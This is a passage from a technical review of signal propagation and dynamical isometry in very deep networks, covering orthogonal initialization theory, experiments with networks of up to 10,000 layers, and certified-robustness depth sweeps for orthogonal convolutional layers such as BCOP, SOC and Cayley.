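The quantity $\chi_1$ is the weight variance times the average squared slope of the activation, and equals the mean squared singular value of one layer's Jacobian. Over $L$ layers, the mean becomes $\chi_1^L$. When $\chi_1$ is below 1, nearby inputs draw together as they pass through the network, and Poole et al. call this the ordered phase. When $\chi_1$ is above 1, they move apart, and the network is in the chaotic phase.

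Gradients obey the same number on the way back, as Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016). In a network of constant width, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by $\chi_1$. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In the ordered phase the decay has a characteristic depth,

$$\xi=-\frac{1}{\ln\chi_1},$$

the number of layers over which the mean squared gradient falls by a factor of $e$. It is about 9.5 layers when $\chi_1=0.9$ and about 100 when $\chi_1=0.99$, and it diverges as $\chi_1$ approaches 1. Critical initialization means choosing $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ so that $\chi_1=1$.

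Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training succeeded up to about six times the characteristic depth, which would be 57 layers at $\chi_1=0.9$. They had no explanation for the factor of six, but the relationship held for both datasets and for different optimizers and training times.

In their experiments with dropout, which switches off random units during training, a stable gradient size was not enough to make deep networks trainable. One can still choose the weights so that gradients keep a stable size, but different random masks make two copies of the same input drift apart, and the gradients from similar inputs no longer agree after many layers. Dropping only a few percent of the units limited training to about 100 layers, a limit predicted by the depth over which inputs stay correlated.

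### Why the right average is not enough

At $\chi_1=1$ the squared singular values of $J$ average 1 at every depth, but individual values can vary widely. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of zero has a mean squared singular value of 1. It preserves the squared length of a random vector on average, but it maps a 99-dimensional subspace to zero.

Products of Gaussian matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, move towards this extreme as they get longer. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, give the largest squared singular value for a wide linear network with $L$ Gaussian layers at $\chi_1=1$:

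$$s_{\max}^2=\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}.$$

The largest squared singular value, $s_{\max}^2$, is 4 for a single layer. For ten layers it is $11^{11}/10^{10}$, about 28.5, so the most amplified direction is stretched by a factor of about 5.3. For 100 layers it is about 273. At large depth it grows linearly, approaching $eL$. Pennington and colleagues write that $s_{\max}$ grows linearly, but by their formula its square does. Since the mean squared singular value stays at 1, most of the other values have to shrink, and the smallest is zero at any depth.

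An uneven singular value spectrum slows training in two ways. Errors along directions with tiny singular values hardly reach the early layers. Along directions with large singular values, a step that suits the rest of the network would overshoot, so the designer has to use a small learning rate.

### Which activations allow dynamical isometry

The Jacobian of a nonlinear network is a product of weight matrices alternating with diagonal matrices of the activation function's slopes. Pennington and colleagues computed its entire spectrum with free probability, a branch of mathematics that deals with products of large random matrices. They found that in wide networks with $\chi_1=1$, each layer adds a fixed amount to the variance of the squared singular values, with separate contributions from the weights and the activation.

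When the mean squared singular value of each layer's Jacobian, $\chi_1$, is 1, Gaussian weights add 1 per layer to the variance of the squared singular values of the network's input-output Jacobian, and orthogonal weights add nothing. An activation whose slope is always 0 or 1 adds another $1/p-1$ per layer, where $p$ is the share of units with slope 1. With orthogonal weights, the inactive units make some of a layer's squared singular values zero, and the larger weights needed to keep $\chi_1$ at 1 raise the others to $1/p$.

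ReLU is one such activation. Another is hard tanh, which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips everything outside that range. For 100 layers, the variances are as follows:

| Activation | Share of units with slope 1 | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear network) | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| Hard tanh with small inputs | 0.999 | 0.1 | 100.1 |

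ReLU networks cannot reach dynamical isometry with either Gaussian or orthogonal weights. The inputs to each ReLU follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so half of them are negative whatever the variance, and $p$ stays at one half. Orthogonal weights help very little. By the formulas of Pennington and colleagues, a ten-layer ReLU network with orthogonal weights has the same largest squared singular value, about 25.8, as a nine-layer linear network with Gaussian weights.

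With hard tanh, the designer can raise $p$ by moving $\sigma_w$ towards 1 and $\sigma_b$ towards 0 while keeping $\chi_1=1$. This makes the inputs to the activation smaller, so fewer of them reach the clipped range. Deeper networks need $p$ closer to 1. Keeping the variance at 1/4 over 200 layers requires about 99.9% of the units to be in the linear range. Smooth sigmoidal (S-shaped) functions such as tanh behave similarly. With Gaussian weights, these adjustments don't help, because the weights add 1 to the variance per layer regardless of the activation.

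*The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2018) showed that a ReLU that bends at −1/2 instead of at zero can also reach dynamical isometry, as can a smoothed ReLU. Both need orthogonal weights. For activations with slope 1 at zero, the paper proves that no other type of random weight matrix gives a stable spectrum as depth grows, because any spread in the weights' singular values accumulates and the activation cannot undo it.

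These results assume random weight matrices with no special structure, so ordinary ReLU networks can still achieve dynamical isometry if their weights are structured. Since $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)=x$, weights that pair each unit with one receiving the negated input can make a layer exactly linear at initialization. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) presents a simple scheme that gives ReLU layers perfect dynamical isometry. In its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks initialized this way consistently outperformed those with He initialization, the standard choice for ReLU.

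Hard tanh, tanh and mirrored ReLU all achieve isometry by making the network almost or exactly linear at initialization. The linearity theorem of Anil and colleagues involves a similar trade-off between norm preservation and nonlinearity, which MaxMin avoids.

### Effects on training speed

Pennington and colleagues tested the theory in 2017 on fully connected networks with 200 layers of 400 units, trained on CIFAR-10. All of the networks started at $\chi_1=1$, so any difference in learning speed had to come from the rest of the spectrum. Tanh networks with orthogonal weights and $\sigma_w^2=1.05$ learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than the slowest ReLU networks. The ranking was the same under all four optimizers they tried. Using orthogonal rather than Gaussian weights made little difference for tanh with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and for ReLU, as the theory predicts. This may explain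 why earlier attempts to use orthogonal starting weights in nonlinear networks gave mixed results.

In orthogonal tanh networks, the number of training steps needed to reach about 25% accuracy grew with depth $L$ as $\sqrt L$ at the best learning rate. This is a low threshold, since guessing gives 10% on a ten-class problem.

They also followed the singular values during training. A network that started close to isometry stayed close for a while. Isometry lasted longest with a small, nonzero $q^*$ rather than with the most isometric start, and that value also gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy. A perfectly isometric tanh network is linear, so some nonlinearity at the start seems to be worth a small loss of isometry.

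In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to convolutions and trained networks of up to 10,000 layers. The next section describes this work.

### A convergence proof for linear networks

A good spectrum at the first step would be worth little if training soon destroyed it. For linear networks, Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, proved that the benefit lasts. Their networks have hidden layers of equal width $m$, start from random orthogonal matrices multiplied by a fixed scale, and minimize the squared error by gradient descent. The theorem requires $m$ to be at least the input dimension and

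$$m\;\ge\; C\,\tilde r\,\kappa^2\left(d_y\left(1+\|W^*\|^2\right)+\log(r/\delta)\right).$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, $d_y$ the number of outputs, $W^*$ the best linear map for the task and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. The rank of the training inputs is $r$, and $\tilde r$ is a related quantity that never exceeds it. The number $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the inputs spread over directions. Depth does not appear in the condition.

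At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, every step reduces the gap between the loss and its minimum by at least a fraction $1/(4\kappa)$. For $\kappa=10$ that is at least 2.5% per step, whether the network has 5 layers or 500. A single-layer linear regression converges at the same rate, up to a constant factor. The learning rate must still shrink in proportion to $1/L$, as in the analysis of Saxe and colleagues.

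The proof works because a deep network can learn by changing each layer very little. Hu and colleagues show that each weight matrix stays within a distance proportional to $1/L$ of its starting point. Together, the changes to all $L$ layers alter the product of any run of consecutive layers short of the full network by at most 10%, so its singular values stay between 0.9 and 1.1 times their starting values throughout training. The bound excludes the product of all the layers because that product has to become the target map.

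A second theorem shows that a narrow network with Gaussian starting weights gets stuck. It applies when width grows more slowly than depth, with no layer wider than the order of $L^{1-\gamma}$ for some positive $\gamma$. With probability at least 0.9, the loss stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times $\|Y\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared target values, for a number of steps that grows exponentially in $L^\gamma$. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5 on this scale, so the network learns almost nothing in that time. Du and Hu had shown in 2019 that Gaussian weights work when width grows in proportion to depth, so the theorem's limit on width could be raised only slightly.

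Multiplying a vector by a Gaussian matrix of finite width changes its length randomly, an effect that disappears in the limit of infinite width. When the matrix has width $d$, the expected squared length stays the same, but the expected length is multiplied by at most $1-0.1/d$. With a width of 100 and 10,000 layers, the expected length is at most 0.005% of the original. The expected squared length remains unchanged because of rare, extremely long outcomes. Orthogonal matrices don't cause these fluctuations because they preserve the length of every vector.

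Hu and colleagues checked both theorems on synthetic data, using linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700. The smallest width that allowed training rose in proportion to depth for Gaussian weights but hardly changed for orthogonal ones.

### Orthogonal at the start or throughout training

The certified networks in this report keep their layers orthogonal at every training step, a much stronger condition than orthogonal initialization. Their norm preservation follows from algebra and does not depend on wide layers or carefully chosen variances. With MaxMin and layers of equal size, all singular values of $J$ equal 1 at almost every input, including those chosen by an attacker. The initialization results describe random weights before the first update, in very wide layers and at typical inputs. Only the theorem of Hu and colleagues extends to later steps, and only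 for linear networks.

The difference matters most for certification. In the 200-layer tanh network with $\sigma_w^2=1.05$, each weight matrix stretches every vector by $\sqrt{1.05}$, and tanh has Lipschitz constant 1. The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is therefore $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, at initialization. At typical inputs, the flattening of tanh offsets this growth and keeps the Jacobian's singular values near 1, but a certificate has to hold at every input. With the product bound, a given margin certifies a radius only about 1/131 as large as it would in a 1-Lipschitz network.

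A drawback of enforcing orthogonality is that the weights can no longer grow where the task requires it. The convergence proof of Hu and colleagues also does not apply, since it covers unconstrained gradient descent in a network without activations. Some experimental evidence is encouraging. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) studies networks built from orthogonal maps and GroupSort, and reports that gradient descent reliably finds functions that match unrestricted networks and in some settings surpass them. The paper studies continual learning, where a network has to keep learning as its data or task changes, so the result does not directly concern certified accuracy.

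Neither orthogonal initialization nor enforced orthogonality guarantees anything about test accuracy. Schoenholz and colleagues' networks reached 100% training accuracy on both datasets but only 55% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they stress that their aim was trainability. Hu and colleagues' theorems concern the training loss. Pennington and colleagues found that better-preserved isometry went with higher test accuracy, but they compared initializations of tanh networks, not networks of different depths.

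Isometry is only a local property, even when it is perfect at every input. MaxMin maps both (3, 5) and (5, 3) to (5, 3), although its Jacobian is orthogonal at each of these points. Images from different classes can therefore move closer together as they pass through more layers, even while every gradient keeps its norm. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot push them apart again in a later layer, as an unconstrained network could, because none of its layers can increase a distance.

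## Training experiments with orthogonally initialized networks of up to 10,000 layers

Until 2018, convolutional networks with hundreds of layers needed skip connections or batch normalization to train. It was unclear whether these components also made the networks more accurate or only made them trainable. To investigate, Xiao and colleagues trained networks of up to 10,000 layers without either component, relying only on well-chosen initial weights.

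### Why a convolutional network has many depth scales

Much of the theory for fully connected networks also applies to convolutional networks. With many channels, a random convolutional network has the same ordered and chaotic phases, separated by the same critical line $\chi_1=1$, on which gradients keep a stable average size. The matrix of a convolution enters the network's Jacobian like any other weight matrix, so dynamical isometry again requires orthogonal weights and an activation such as tanh.

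Convolutional networks differ in that their values have positions. Let $h^l_\alpha$ and $h^l_{\alpha'}$ be the values at two positions of one image in layer $l$, and let $\Sigma^l_{\alpha,\alpha'}$ be their covariance over the random draw of the weights. If a one-dimensional kernel covers $2k+1$ positions and its weights have the same variance at each, then

$$\Sigma^{l+1}_{\alpha,\alpha'}=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2k+1}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi(h^l_{\alpha+\beta})\,\phi(h^l_{\alpha'+\beta})\right].$$

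The new covariance is an average over neighbouring pairs with the same spacing. Repeating this at every layer blurs the covariances until they no longer depend on a pair's location in the image.

A Fourier transform splits the blurring into separate spatial frequencies. Each layer multiplies the component at frequency $f$ by a factor $\lambda_f$, which is the Fourier transform of the way the kernel distributes its weight variance over positions. On the critical line, the component therefore falls by a factor of $e$ over

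$$\xi_f=-\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda_f|}$$

layers. A fully connected network has one such depth scale, and a convolutional network has one for each frequency. The table gives the scales, in layers, for a signal of eight positions that wraps around at the edges and a kernel of three positions.

| Cycles across the signal | Variance spread evenly | 95% of variance at the centre | All variance at the centre |
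|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 4.6 | 68 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.9 | 19 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.5 | 11 | infinite |
| 4 | 0.9 | 9.5 | infinite |

With an even spread, only the uniform component persists through many layers. After 50 layers, even the slowest-shrinking of the others is down to about 0.002% of its starting size. A very deep convolutional network then processes an image much as a fully connected network would, which defeats the purpose of using convolutions.

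Norm preservation does not prevent this kind of attenuation. An orthogonal convolution preserves the length of every signal, but if it is random and mixes neighbouring positions, it still evens out the covariances.

### Two ways to draw a random orthogonal convolution

Xiao and colleagues took their method for generating orthogonal kernels from the literature on wavelets, where Kautsky and Turcajová had published it in 1994. For a kernel of $k$ by $k$ positions, it has three steps:

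1. Start with a 1-by-1 kernel that holds the identity matrix, so that the layer changes nothing.
2. Draw two random projection matrices $P$ and $Q$, each of which splits the channels' vector space into two perpendicular parts. Compose the current kernel with the 2-by-2 kernel
$$\begin{pmatrix}PQ & P\,\bar Q\\ \bar P\,Q & \bar P\,\bar Q\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{where } \bar P=I-P \text{ and } \bar Q=I-Q.$$
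Repeat this step with new matrices until it has happened $k-1$ times.
3. Multiply the matrix at every position by one random matrix $H$ with orthonormal rows, which sets the number of input channels.

The 2-by-2 kernel uses $Q$ to split the signal into two perpendicular parts, leaving one in place and shifting the other by one pixel along one axis, and uses $P$ to do the same along the other axis. Because the parts are perpendicular, shifting one of them does not change the signal's total length. BCOP, the layer from Li's group, builds on the same operations but learns the projections, so its kernels remain orthogonal throughout training.

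Kernels from this procedure spread their weights over all positions, so the network loses spatial detail with depth. Delta-Orthogonal initialization avoids this loss by skipping the second step. It puts $H$ at the centre of the kernel and zeros everywhere else, which makes every depth scale infinite. A 3-by-3 kernel with 128 input and 128 output channels has 16,384 nonzero weights out of 147,456. At the start, each layer mixes the channels at every pixel without using neighbouring pixels, and training can fill in the other eight positions. Because the nonzero weights never fall outside the image, the layer is orthogonal even with zero padding.

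### Results at up to 10,000 layers

All the networks use tanh. Three convolutions first increase the number of channels and reduce the image to 7 by 7 positions for MNIST or 8 by 8 for CIFAR-10. The networks then apply between 2 and 10,000 further 3-by-3 convolutions, average pooling and one fully connected layer. The deepest networks have 128 channels and about 1.5 billion weights, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues left out common training aids such as lowering the learning rate over time.

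The first experiments used networks of 10 to 600 layers, trained on MNIST with many different weight variances. Training succeeded for networks up to about six times as deep as the characteristic depth, the same multiple that Schoenholz's group had found for fully connected networks.

The next experiment compared orthogonal and Gaussian weights of the same variance in a 4,000-layer network initialized on the critical line and trained on MNIST. With orthogonal kernels from the three-step procedure, test accuracy passed 60% after one pass through the training data and reached 95% after 10,000 steps. With Gaussian weights, both training and test accuracy were still below 60% after 90,000 steps.

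The experiments used Delta-Orthogonal initialization to train networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers. The number of passes through the data did not depend on depth. At 10,000 layers, test accuracy was 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 accuracy is low partly because the early downsampling, which kept the computation manageable, discards detail. A 50-layer network without downsampling reached 89.90%, about the same as the best result the researchers could find for any tanh network (89.82%). With downsampling, accuracy did not exceed 82% at any depth.

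### Falling test accuracy at full training accuracy

The paper is best known for its 10,000-layer networks, but another experiment tests more directly whether depth helps. Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10, using orthogonal kernels spread over all positions. Training accuracy reached 100%, except perhaps in the 8,192-layer network, which they stopped training early. But test accuracy fell as depth increased, to about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only slightly better than a fully connected one. Vanishing gradients cannot be the cause, since these networks fitted their training data completely.

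One experiment tested whether lost spatial detail caused the decline in test accuracy. It compared five non-orthogonal Gaussian initializations that differed only in how they spread variance across the kernel, from all of it at the centre to an even spread. From about 35 layers on, test accuracy fell faster the more evenly the variance was spread. With the even spread, accuracy was already below 70% at 259 layers, so orthogonality only delays this decline.

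Delta-Orthogonal initialization prevents the decline, but Xiao and colleagues write that the test performance of plain convolutional networks still seems to saturate after tens or hundreds of layers. They conclude that skip connections and batch normalization not only make training possible but probably also help define a good class of models.

### Why a trainable network may fail to generalize

In *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019) explain how depth can harm test accuracy without impairing training. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays fixed during training and determines both how fast the network learns and what it predicts after training.

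On the critical line, as depth increases, the kernel's value for any two different images approaches one third of its value for an image paired with itself. The network can still learn the training set because the kernel still distinguishes each training image from the others. However, a new image has nearly the same kernel value with every training image, so the prediction tends towards the average label. The part of the prediction that depends on the image shrinks in proportion to 1/depth, which is slow enough for a network with thousands of layers to keep some of its accuracy.

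Away from the critical line, deep networks keep only one of the two properties. In the chaotic phase, the informative part of the prediction vanishes exponentially with depth. Deep convolutional networks initialized in this phase fitted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images perfectly but scored about 10% on the test set, no better than guessing. In the ordered phase, the prediction stays informative at any depth, but training time grows exponentially with depth.

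The theory may also explain the decline in the 2018 experiment. Once the non-uniform components have decayed, the kernel of a convolutional network is almost identical to that of a fully connected one. This result matches the experiment only loosely, because it holds for networks that flatten the final image into a vector, whereas the 2018 networks ended in average pooling. Pooling makes the informative part larger, but that part still shrinks as 1/depth.

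In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for orthogonal and Gaussian weights, so it cannot explain why orthogonal networks learn faster. Guillen and Gerken (2026), in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, therefore study networks of finite width, where the outcome varies from one random draw to the next. Each layer adds to this variation. In a linear network whose values have variance $K$, the amount added is

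$$\langle z^4\rangle-\langle z^2\rangle^2=3K^2-K^2=2K^2$$

with Gaussian weights, and

$$\langle z^4\rangle-3\langle z^2\rangle^2=3K^2-3K^2=0$$

with orthogonal ones. In tanh networks the orthogonal term is not exactly zero, but the variation levels off with depth instead of continuing to grow. Day, Kahn and Roberts had observed this in simulations in 2023, and Guillen and Gerken derived it and confirmed it on networks 50 units wide. Their result covers fully connected networks before training, so it concerns the reliability of the start and not test accuracy.

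### Sparse networks and ReLU networks

Nowak, Gniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger*, trained 1,000-layer tanh networks on CIFAR-10 after removing seven-eighths of the weights. Their method builds a sparse orthogonal matrix by multiplying the identity by random rotations, each affecting only two coordinates, until enough entries are nonzero. It then puts the result at the kernel's centre. The ranges in the table come from different rules for how many weights each layer keeps.

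| Starting weights | Share of weights kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Orthogonal | 100% | 80.71% |
| Sparse, exactly orthogonal | 12.5% | 46.59% to 79.60% |
| Sparse, approximately orthogonal | 12.5% | 10.00% to 39.08% |
| Sparse, orthogonality not restored | 12.5% | 10.00% to 16.05% |

The approximate method fails mainly because it makes the reshaped kernel orthogonal, which does not make the convolution orthogonal. Errors too small to matter in a shallow network also make training fail at this depth. If each layer shortened the gradient by 1%, about 0.004% of its length would remain after 1,000 layers.

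ReLU networks with independent random weights cannot reach dynamical isometry, but they can still train at great depth if their layers share a suitable structure. In *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025) trained MNIST classifiers with 64 units per layer. Each plain layer computes $A^T\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx+b)$. They either drew new orthogonal matrices $A$ and $B$ for every layer or set both to the same matrix $Q$ throughout the network. They also tried a residual layer, $x+A^T\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx+b)$ with $B$ orthogonal and $A=-2B$, whose Jacobian is exactly orthogonal at initialization. The table gives mean test accuracy in percent.

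| Layers | Plain, new matrices in every layer | Plain, one shared matrix | Residual, orthogonal Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.37 | 96.72 | 96.97 |
| 20 | 94.41 | 97.09 | 96.72 |
| 50 | 91.49 | 97.22 | 96.23 |
| 100 | 11.35 | 97.19 | 93.45 |
| 200 | 11.35 | 97.20 | 83.63 |

If every layer has its own matrices, each ReLU removes a different set of directions, and after enough layers hardly any gradient is left. When all layers share one matrix $Q$, the product $QQ^T$ between neighbouring layers is the identity, and applying ReLU again to the same values changes nothing. The whole stack is therefore equivalent to the single layer $Q^T\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Qx)$ at initialization, and the ReLUs after the first remove no further directions. The layers need to share $Q$ only at initialization, and Massucco and colleagues let all the weights change freely afterwards.

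The networks in the residual column start with a perfect Jacobian, yet their accuracy falls by 13 percentage points between 5 and 200 layers. The shared-matrix networks discard many directions at initialization but lose no accuracy over that range. These results fit poorly with the view that better gradient preservation makes a better deep network. One possible reason for the residual networks' decline is that each layer acts like an absolute value in rotated coordinates, so 200 layers fold the input space 200 times before training begins. The shared-matrix network starts with the nonlinearity of a single layer. It gains almost nothing from depth beyond 20 layers, although MNIST leaves little room for improvement.

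The starting weights do not have to be random. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) set almost all the weights of a convolutional network with skip connections to zero, so that all its features started out identical. Tiny irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics processors were enough to make the features diverge, and the network still reached high accuracy on standard benchmarks. They also tested a design that replaces the random matrix in Delta-Orthogonal initialization with a scaled identity.

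### Keeping the layers close to orthogonal during training

Most of these experiments don't constrain the weights to stay orthogonal once training begins. *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition* (Qi, You and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty for each convolution's deviation from orthogonality throughout training, and tests it on ImageNet. The networks have no normalization. Each convolution starts as the identity, and the activation is $\max(y,b)$, a ReLU with a learned threshold $b$ that starts at −1.

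Each component contributed to accuracy. At 34 layers, a plain network with ordinary ReLU and standard starting weights reached 63.09%, while the full design reached 70.45%, or 68.55% without the penalty. Near-orthogonal convolutions with ordinary ReLU reached only 46.83%, worse than with no orthogonality, because the convolutions could no longer compensate for what ReLU removes.

They also varied the depth, with and without skip connections. The table shows test accuracy in percent, without dropout.

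| Layers | Near-orthogonal, plain | Near-orthogonal, with skip connections | Standard residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 67.94 | 69.06 | 69.67 |
| 34 | 70.45 | 72.17 | 73.29 |
| 50 | 70.73 | 74.20 | 76.60 |
| 101 | 70.38 | 75.44 | 77.37 |

The plain network trains at 101 layers, but adding layers beyond about 34 does not improve it. With skip connections, the same kind of network improves by more than three points between 34 and 101 layers. This agrees with the conclusion Xiao's group drew two years earlier.

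Qi and colleagues suggest that the 10,000-layer networks may have had low accuracy because they lost their isometry during training. The penalty adds 1.9 points at 34 layers, which gives this some support. But the plateau appears even with the penalty, so lost isometry is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The question remains partly open because Qi and colleagues' networks are only nearly isometric. The activation still blocks the gradient wherever a value falls below $b$, and the penalty does not make the convolutions exactly orthogonal.

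### The missing Lipschitz bound

None of these experiments certified robustness, and the networks would have been poorly suited to it. Nowak and colleagues initialized their 1,000-layer networks with orthogonal matrices multiplied by 1.0247, a scale that puts tanh networks on the critical line. The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is therefore about $4\times10^{10}$ before training, and training can raise it further. A penalty like the one Qi's group used keeps the bound much smaller but does not fix it at 1. If the largest singular value were 1.01 in each of 101 layers, the bound would be 2.7, and a given margin would certify little more than a third of the radius it would certify with a bound of 1.

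These networks may also have been trainable partly because their Lipschitz constants can exceed 1, which lets later layers separate images that earlier layers have brought close together. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this, and it must classify images not only correctly but by a wide margin. The 100% training accuracy of the very deep networks on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that a certified network of the same depth could fit the same images.

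## Depth sweeps: certified accuracy of plain orthogonal networks from 5 to 40 layers

Much of the evidence on depth in networks with a robustness certificate comes from one family of architectures, LipConvnet. Singla and Feizi introduced it in 2021 to compare their SOC layer with BCOP, and trained it at eight depths from 5 to 40 layers. Later papers repeated the sweep with other layers, activations and losses.

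### The LipConvnet architecture

LipConvnet-n has n convolutions, where n is a multiple of 5, followed by a fully connected layer that produces the logits. The convolutions form five stages of equal length. Each stage has n/5 − 1 orthogonal convolutions that keep the image size, followed by one that halves the height and width. MaxMin follows every convolution, and there are no skip connections. The table describes the convolutions that keep the image size and gives the number of values each stage outputs.

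| Stage | Image size | Channels | Weights per convolution | Values leaving the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 32 | 9,216 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 64 | 36,864 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 128 | 147,456 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 256 | 589,824 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 2 × 2 | 512 | 2,359,296 | 1,024 |

In networks of 10 or more layers, each added convolution has as many outputs as inputs, so it preserves the norm of every signal and gradient. The convolutions that shrink the image discard part of the signal, but every network has five of them, regardless of depth. If only norms mattered, LipConvnet-40 should train as well as LipConvnet-10.

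Singla and Feizi trained each network for 200 passes through the data. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by ten after 50 passes and again after 150. They used a small weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, for SOC networks but not for BCOP networks, because it significantly reduced BCOP's accuracy. The training settings were otherwise the same at every depth.

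### Clean and certified accuracy by depth

Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy at radius 36/255, in percent.

| Layers | BCOP, CIFAR-10 | SOC, CIFAR-10 | BCOP, CIFAR-100 | SOC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.35 / 58.01 | 75.78 / 59.16 | 42.61 / 28.67 | 42.73 / 27.82 |
| 10 | 74.47 / 58.48 | 76.48 / 60.82 | 42.08 / 27.75 | 43.71 / 29.39 |
| 15 | 73.86 / 57.39 | 76.68 / 61.30 | 39.98 / 26.17 | 42.93 / 28.79 |
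| 20 | 69.84 / 52.10 | 76.43 / 61.92 | 36.13 / 22.50 | 43.07 / 29.18 |
| 25 | 68.26 / 49.92 | 75.19 / 60.18 | 28.41 / 16.34 | 43.31 / 28.59 |
| 30 | 64.11 / 43.39 | 74.47 / 59.04 | 26.87 / 14.03 | 42.90 / 28.74 |
| 35 | 63.05 / 41.72 | 73.70 / 58.44 | 21.71 / 10.33 | 42.44 / 28.31 |
| 40 | 60.17 / 38.87 | 71.63 / 54.36 | 19.97 / 8.66 | 41.83 / 27.98 |

On CIFAR-10, BCOP gains half a point of certified accuracy between 5 and 10 layers but has lost almost 20 points by 40 layers. SOC peaks at 20 layers and then loses 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100, BCOP is best at 5 layers and falls to 8.66%, while SOC's accuracy hardly changes with depth. Any benefit from depth is small, with the largest gain over the 5-layer network being 2.8 points, for SOC on CIFAR-10.

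Certified accuracy is lower at 40 layers both because the networks misclassify more images and because they classify more of the remaining images by too small a margin. On CIFAR-10, BCOP loses 19.6 points of certified accuracy and 14.3 points of clean accuracy between 10 and 40 layers, so misclassification accounts for nearly three-quarters of the loss. For SOC, it accounts for 4.8 of the 7.6 points lost between 20 and 40 layers. The rest of the loss comes from smaller margins, which reduce the share of correctly classified images that are also certified from 79% to 65% for BCOP and from 81% to 76% for SOC.

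At a depth of 40, the two layer types differ by 15.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.3 points on CIFAR-100. Gradient norm preservation cannot explain this gap, because both are orthogonal by construction.

*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) added the Cayley layer to the comparison. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy rises from 55.92% at 5 layers to 57.99% at 10, then falls to 51.88% at 20, 38.68% at 30 and 27.90% at 40. At 40 layers, Cayley is 11 points below BCOP. Of the three layers, only SOC avoids this collapse, so an explanation of the collapse has to cover both Cayley and BCOP.

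### Approximation error

SOC computes a matrix exponential from a finite number of terms, so its layers are only approximately orthogonal. If $A$ is the matrix in the exponent and the layer keeps $k$ terms, Singla and Feizi prove that

$$\left\|\exp(A)-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{A^i}{i!}\right\|_2\le\frac{\|A\|_2^k}{k!}.$$

The largest norm of $A$ measured in trained networks was just below 1.8. With the 12 terms used for evaluation, the error per layer is at most $2.4\times10^{-6}$.

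*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier warning that this truncation could raise the Lipschitz constant of SOC layers above 1. In the depth sweeps, the excess is negligible. Singla and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant of every SOC layer in their trained networks. The product of these estimates differed from 1 by at most $2.5\times10^{-5}$ in each network, and correcting the certificates changed each accuracy by at most 0.01 points.

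During training, SOC keeps only six terms, and the same formula then allows an error of 4.7% per layer. Most of that error is in direction, however. Every eigenvalue of $A$ is an imaginary number $i\theta$, and the six-term sum multiplies the length along the corresponding direction by

$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{(i\theta)^k}{k!}\right| .$$

For $\theta$ up to 1.8, this factor lies between 1 and about 1.005. Over 40 layers, truncation could make a gradient grow by about a fifth but could not shrink it, so truncation is an unlikely cause of SOC's decline.

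It is less clear whether approximation error causes the collapse in BCOP. BCOP builds each kernel from projection matrices, and any error in them carries over into the kernel. Singla and Feizi point out that no bound on this error exists, and the later measurements cover only SOC. But approximation error cannot be the general cause of the collapse, because the Cayley layer uses an exact formula and its accuracy declines even more.

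### Harder optimization in BCOP

A 3 by 3 BCOP kernel with $n$ channels needs five $2n$ by $2n$ matrices that must stay orthogonal throughout training. The matrices are this large because BCOP doubles the number of channels to address the disconnectedness of its kernels, as described earlier. LipConvnet-5 contains 21 such matrices and LipConvnet-40 contains 196. Singla and Feizi list the need for these matrices among BCOP's drawbacks, since optimizing under orthogonality constraints is known to be difficult.

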